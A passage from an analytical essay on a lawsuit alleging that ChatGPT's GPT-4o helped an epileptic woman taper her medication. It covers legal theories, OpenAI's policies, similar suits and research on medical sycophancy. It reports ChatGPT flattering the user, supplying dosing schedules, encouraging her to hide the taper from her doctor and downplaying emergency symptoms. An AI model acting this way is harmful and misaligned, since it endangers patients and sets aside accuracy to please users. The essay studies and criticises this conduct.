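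A judge may still hesitate, because ChatGPT gives personal health answers to a huge number of people and many of the answers are useful. If every answer were the unlicensed practice of medicine, OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. A court could avoid that by limiting the claim to replies that set out a course of treatment, such as doses, or tell a patient to disregard a doctor's instructions.

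A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products to imply that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. OpenAI could argue that the legislature would have banned chatbots from giving personal medical advice if it had wanted to. The parents could answer that the new law adds to the older licensing rules and doesn't replace them. None of the published exchanges shows ChatGPT posing as a doctor, so the new law probably doesn't help the parents.

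The claim is also weaker because Wan was in Seattle, and regulators generally treat medicine as practiced where the patient is. OpenAI could argue that California's licensing law protects only patients in California. The parents would have to persuade the court that designing and running ChatGPT from San Francisco is enough for California's law to apply, or rely on Washington's licensing law.

I think the medical-practice claim has a reasonable chance of surviving a demurrer, at least for the dosing schedule, but the parents could win without it. Ordinary negligence requires them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, whether or not ChatGPT was practising medicine.

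### The Model Spec and copyrighted text

The parents also cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, to suggest that OpenAI protected publishers more firmly than patients. According to Colliander, they argue that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a fixed rule, but makes the limit on medical advice a default that a user can negotiate away.

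Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Users and outside developers (businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) cannot override the rules at the top. Developers can change some of the rules below that, and users can change others. The copyright rule is among those at the top, so a model should refuse to print the full lyrics of a protected song however often a user asks.

Under the medical rule, models should give people useful information without giving regulated advice. The rule is adjustable, as the parents say, but in the 2025 editions it appears that developers could adjust it and users could not. OpenAI revised the document several times that year. The relevant edition is probably that of 18 December 2025, the last before the taper began, and the rule's label is worth checking there.

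If the label was still "developer", the parents are right that the medical rule was less strict than the copyright rule but wrong that Wan could have waived it. That might help them, because GPT-4o would then have broken OpenAI's own rule, and they could argue that OpenAI knew what a safe answer looked like and released a model that didn't reliably give one. If the label was "user", their description is accurate. Even then, a default applies until someone changes it, and repeatedly asking for a schedule doesn't clearly change it.

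The comparison with copyright is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI had a sensible reason to make the medical rule flexible. A request for the full text of a song is fairly easy to recognise, but medical advice is harder to distinguish from ordinary information, and a hospital may want a model that discusses doses with its doctors. OpenAI could still have adopted a narrow rule that nobody could override, such as never helping a patient hide from her doctor that she is stopping a seizure drug.

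The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't always follow it. A stricter label might not have changed what GPT-4o wrote.

OpenAI's usage policies, a separate document, set out what customers may do with its products. Since October 2025, they have barred customers from using the products to provide tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When some journalists took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

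OpenAI could say that Wan broke this policy by seeking a personal treatment plan without a doctor, but the wording better fits a business advising clients than a patient asking about herself. The policy also shows that OpenAI knew some tailored medical advice requires a licence, which is close to what the parents are trying to prove.

### OpenAI's statement and its defences in other suits

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the New York Times that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. Colliander reports that OpenAI says newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

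GPT-4o was an older model by January 2026, but OpenAI was still offering it, so its age is not much of a defence. If OpenAI already had a newer model that would have handled Wan's symptoms better, the parents could cite it as proof that a safer design was possible. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that they may do so in strict liability cases.

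OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raine lawsuit gives the best indication of how it might defend this one. It argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It cited terms that told users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the Winters case, OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

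OpenAI has not publicly made these arguments against Wan, but some facts would support them. She was an adult and an engineer who worked on machine learning. She raised the idea of lowering her dose, declined a blood test and carried on after her father begged her to listen to her doctors.

Those facts might reduce the damages without defeating the case. California juries divide responsibility by percentage. If a jury set the parents' losses at $10 million and found Wan 40% responsible, the award would fall to about $6 million. OpenAI would owe nothing only if the jury rejected all the claims, for example because it decided she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT.

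The warnings against relying on ChatGPT for medical advice are also harder to reconcile with how OpenAI promotes its products. Winters's lawyers point out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, in January 2026, the month Wan's taper began. OpenAI presented it as a way "to support, not replace, medical care", which is consistent with its defence. But a company that invites people to ask about their health should expect them to act on the answers.

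Since the start of 2026, California law has barred a company that developed an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and blame the user.

### The Nelson and Winters suits

Samuel Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They allege that he was following ChatGPT's advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, and suggested he could add the allergy drug Benadryl. Sedatives and opioids can each slow breathing, and taking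 them together is more dangerous.

In both Nelson's case and Wan's, ChatGPT allegedly gave specific advice about drugs to someone who then died. The medical cause may be easier to prove in Nelson's case, because an overdose leaves drugs in the blood, whereas SUDEP also kills people who take their medicine as prescribed. But no specialist was overseeing Nelson's use of the drugs he was mixing, so his case has no obvious counterpart to Poolos, whose treatment of Wan ChatGPT allegedly undermined.

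Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued on 22 July 2026. He alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and advised him to stay in a recliner and wait for eight to ten more episodes before treating his dizzy spells as serious. On 13 July 2025 he nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in both lungs. According to his complaint, his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots. Tech Justice Law quotes him as saying he had serious symptoms for six weeks.

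The details are very similar to those in Wan's case. Hours before the emergency, Winters mentioned tenderness in his groin, a possible sign of a clot in a vein, and GPT-4o allegedly called it "not something dangerous". It allegedly told Wan on her last night that the pain in her head was "not dangerous". Winters's complaint also alleges that warnings to see a doctor became rarer as his conversations grew longer, much as the Times reportedly found in Wan's January planning. Lawyers chose these examples, but the resemblance makes it less likely that Wan's case was a one-off.

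An October 2026 suit resembles Wan's case even more closely on medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Rosenthal was hospitalized with mental health problems. Like Winters, he can testify about what he believed and why he followed the advice, whereas Wan's parents have only her messages and other people's memories.

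All of these suits claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, or something close to it, and no court appears to have ruled on that claim by early December 2026. Nelson's case may be the clearest test because he lived in California, so OpenAI could not argue that the state's licensing law was not meant to protect him.

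## Why GPT-4o might have agreed, and whether later models would

The replies that Wan's parents complain of look like sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy or safety. In an unusually clear example from the complaint, Cara reports, ChatGPT praised Wan's "very robust avoidance strategy" after she declined the blood test. OpenAI had publicly described this fault in GPT-4o more than eight months before she began her taper.

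### Training on approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company refines a chat model after its basic training. The model first learns from examples of good replies. It then writes replies to many prompts, a set of reward signals scores each reply, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

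A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a cautious reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and safety but only 0.3 for user approval, while an agreeable reply scores 0.5 for accuracy and safety and 0.9 for approval. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the cautious reply scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.54. If approval counts for half, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards agreement although nobody intended that.

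On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

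None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

User approval is an especially poor guide to the quality of medical advice because people give it straight away. They can give a hopeful dosing schedule a thumbs-up weeks before they learn whether it was safe, and those who die can't correct their ratings.

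The withdrawn update did not produce the replies in this case. Wan's questions about splitting her antidepressant were from May 2025 and the taper was from January 2026, by which time OpenAI had gone back to an earlier version of GPT-4o and then revised it further. But that earlier version had also been trained with rewards for replies people liked, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

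Research outside OpenAI suggests that the problem is general. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found that people who rate replies for chatbot training tended to prefer those that matched the user's views. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford later trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the task, and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

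### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." Its example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after a hundred messages about how to carry out a plan, it tends to keep helping rather than object. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the opening messages of a very long chat eventually drop out, along with any warning they contained.

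Wan used ChatGPT far more than most people do. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week. If that count includes ChatGPT's replies, she had roughly one exchange every nine waking minutes. The Straits Times reports that she sometimes chatted for hours, late into the night.

Heavy use also makes a person more likely to see a rare failure. If one reply in a thousand were dangerously agreeable, someone who received 750 replies a week would see about three such replies a month, while someone who received ten a week would see about one in nearly two years.

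But 1,500 messages a week may have been spread over dozens of chats, so the total does not show how long any of them ran. The best sign that length mattered is 凤凰网's account of the January planning, in which ChatGPT first advised seeing a doctor but shifted to praise over several hours. That closely fits OpenAI's description. Wan's repeated requests could also have caused the shift, even in a short chat.

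### Memory and earlier messages

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on past chats unless the user turns this off, so a new conversation may begin with assumptions from an old one. If Wan had told ChatGPT that her doctors were too cautious and that medicines dulled her thinking, stored memories of this could have influenced its answers weeks later. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

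The 2025 reply about patients who are "highly cognitively sensitive" could be an example, since it presents Wan's worry as a medical fact about her. The idea may equally have come from a few lines earlier in the same chat.

Memory could also have protected her. A chatbot with access to her diagnosis and a description of her seizures had good reason to treat her account of losing time on the sofa as a possible seizure.

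No public evidence shows which of these mechanisms operated in Wan's case, or whether any did. GPT-4o may simply have done what she asked, as it would have for a stranger in a new chat. OpenAI could investigate by running her messages through a saved copy of the model, once with her history and once without. If the bad advice appeared both times, memory and long conversations would be much weaker explanations.

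### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

On 29 January 2026, the day of Wan's appointment with her primary-care doctor, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. It retired the model on schedule, the day before Wan's body was found. The retirement was therefore not a response to her death, and it is not evidence that OpenAI recognised a fault in what GPT-4o had told her.

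Some users still had access to GPT-4o after its withdrawal on 13 February. Outside developers could use it through OpenAI's programming interface. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

By January 2026, ChatGPT used a newer model by default, so Wan would have had to pick GPT-4o from a menu. OpenAI could argue that she passed over a safer model. Her parents could answer that OpenAI had restored a model it knew to be less safe because some customers liked its manner. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so the 0.1% figure still represented hundreds of thousands of people.

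GPT-4o may not have written every reply. Cara describes it as the model Wan "largely" used. OpenAI had also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. If a newer model wrote any of the February reassurances, OpenAI's point about an older version would be much weaker. The company's records should show which model wrote each message.

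### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's own tests offer some support for its claim that newer models do better. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with the model in August 2025, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early use, OpenAI measured 69% less sycophancy toward free users and 75% less toward paying users than with GPT-4o.

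OpenAI's main health test is HealthBench, which it published in May 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading replies to its 5,000 conversations. GPT-4o scored 32%, while o3, a reasoning model from the same spring, scored 60%. The gap suggests that OpenAI already had a model with better medical judgement long before Wan's taper. But most HealthBench conversations contain only one user message, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would hold its position through an evening-long conversation.

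OpenAI has tested longer conversations mainly for mental-health emergencies. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI also says the updated model is more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the work closest to Wan's situation. ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user said in earlier chats and consults them when a later request might be dangerous. In tests across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 39%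 improvement could mean a rise from 30% to about 42%, or from 70% to about 97%.

These summaries would probably not have helped Wan, because they cover only self-harm and harm to others. She wanted to speak better in interviews and keep her life in the United States, and she was hurting herself by accident, so a system that looks for harmful intent would find none.

### Tests in which patients push back

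In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), independent researchers Chen, Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether models give in on medical questions. They asked five models to write advice based on false claims about drugs, such as telling people to avoid Tylenol and take acetaminophen instead, although these are the same medicine. GPT-4o and the two other OpenAI models complied every time. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4o refused 94% of the time, so it had the knowledge to spot the error but complied by default.

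*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) is the most relevant test of newer models. It uses 600 conversations in which a simulated patient holds an unsafe belief and sends five messages. The patient first just asks, then appeals in successive messages to personal experience, friends and family, and articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. A physician checked the safe answer for every case, and another language model graded the replies of 20 models. On a sample of 100 conversations, the grader and two human annotators agreed 92.5% of the time on average.

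The models supported the unsafe belief in only 5.9% of replies to the opening question. That rose to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience, and to 75.7% by the last message. So the models mostly gave the safe answer at first, but one message along the lines of "I've done this before and I was fine" was often enough to change it. This weakens the idea that Wan's enormous chat history was necessary for what happened.

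The only OpenAI product model in the test, GPT-5.4-Mini, did best. It supported the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies, against 50.5% for all 20 models together, but it did so at least once in half of its conversations. The 21.9% figure may be slightly low, since in half of the runs the researchers had instructed the models to ignore the patient's opinions. OpenAI's larger models may well be more robust than this small, cheap one. Joy and Farhan did not test GPT-4o, so their results can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved.

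Their grader counted a reply as unsafe if it contained warnings but still helped the patient go ahead. This strict rule is right for a case like Wan's, where ChatGPT reportedly advised her to consult a doctor and then supplied the schedule. Many of the failed replies mentioned the risk, recommended professional care and then gave conditional permission or help with doses.

A second large study, *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates. It covered 1.2 million trials on five models whose weights anyone can download, using 500 medical questions. The models abandoned a correct answer 7.0% of the time when a user challenged it with a false claim, and endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the original question. Both users who said they were physicians and laypeople sometimes changed the models' answers, but the physicians did so more often,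 which suggests that the models responded to the user's status rather than to the merits of the claim.

Two models appear in both studies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.4% of challenges in the trials by Ping and colleagues but supported the unsafe belief in 34.9% of its replies in Joy and Farhan's study. For Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were about 9% and 65.4%. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests. Ping and colleagues challenged a factual answer once, while Joy and Farhan kept pressing for permission to do something risky. (GPT-OSS-120B was also the grader in the first study, so it graded its own answers.) Wan repeatedly asked for permission and help, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to her case. A company can therefore truthfully report a very low rate of sycophancy from a test that barely resembles her conversations.

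### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested for another failure that occurred in February, not sending a patient for urgent help. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, eleven days after Wan's estimated date of death. It examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January.

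The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. They varied details such as the patient's sex and race and what relatives said, producing 960 interactions. Fox News reports that ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well but recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

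Two of the results involve situations much like Wan's. In most of the emergencies the system missed, the danger depended on how a condition was changing over time, as it does when a patient's seizures get longer during a taper. The system was also nearly 12 times more likely to play down the symptoms when a relative in the scenario said it was nothing serious. Wan said the same thing herself the day after she went silent on the phone.

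Ramaswamy acknowledged that the team used written scenarios instead of real conversations and tested the service at only one point in time. ChatGPT Health also had to choose one fixed level of urgency, whereas in ordinary use it could have asked questions first. The study is still strong evidence that replacing GPT-4o with a newer health product had not solved the problem by early 2026, though it is weak evidence about the product at the end of that year.

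### The gap in the tests

| Test | Newest OpenAI model or product | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | One request | False claims about drugs |
| GPT-5 system card | GPT-5 | Not comparable: test scores and live use | Sycophancy in general |
| Mount Sinai | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | One scenario at a time | Need for emergency care |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Long chats and several chats | Self-harm and harm to others |
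| Joy and Farhan | GPT-5.4-Mini | Five patient messages | Medicines, self-care and symptoms |
| Ping and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | One or two user messages | Medical facts |

None of these tests covers OpenAI's newest models as of December 2026 or follows a patient for weeks. Joy and Farhan's medication cases include risky changes to treatment, but their overall figure for medication cases also covers others, such as antibiotics for viral infections. No published test seems to examine whether a chatbot will help a patient stop an effective prescribed drug and hide this from their doctor.

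Such a test would be fairly easy to build. A simulated patient with epilepsy could talk to ChatGPT in Chinese over 25 simulated days, with its memory feature on, and report a memory lapse one day and trouble speaking another. Physicians could then record the first day ChatGPT told her to stop the taper and call her clinic. Going by OpenAI's statement, newer models are probably less sycophantic on average, but until someone runs this test, nobody outside the company can tell whether they would have treated Wan differently.

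### The cost of refusing

OpenAI could avoid many of these failures by making ChatGPT refuse every question about medicines, but patients would lose too much useful help. Ramaswamy, whose study is among the most critical, told Fox News that chatbots can be "genuinely useful" for looking up a medicine's effects and side effects, or for questions that a short appointment left unanswered. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* lists unsafe advice on medicines among the main dangers to patients, but it aims to make their use of chatbots safer rather than end it.

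Refusing to answer can also be dangerous. Someone who has gone more than a week without lamotrigine after losing a suitcase may need to know about the risk of a rash before taking the usual dose again. A chatbot that replied only "ask your doctor" on a Saturday night would leave that person to guess. Excessive caution also causes problems. The Mount Sinai team found that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in about two-thirds of the mild cases, which in real life would send people to crowded emergency departments unnecessarily.

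Commercial pressure also discourages refusals. In the notice announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Many users would welcome that, but in January Wan might have seen a firm warning about lamotrigine as that kind of response.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method it calls safe completions, which trains a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. A model trained this way could have given Wan the explanation without the schedule. The five-message tests don't establish whether the method still works when a user pressures the model for a whole evening.

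Telling a model to stand firm also solves only part of the problem. Joy and Farhan tried an instruction to ignore the patient's later comments and corrections, which cut unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%. But a patient's later comments often contain the important facts. Wan's included a blank spell, trouble speaking and, at the end, a question about going back on the drug. Refusing all medication questions would have kept a chatbot from writing her taper, but also from answering that last question.
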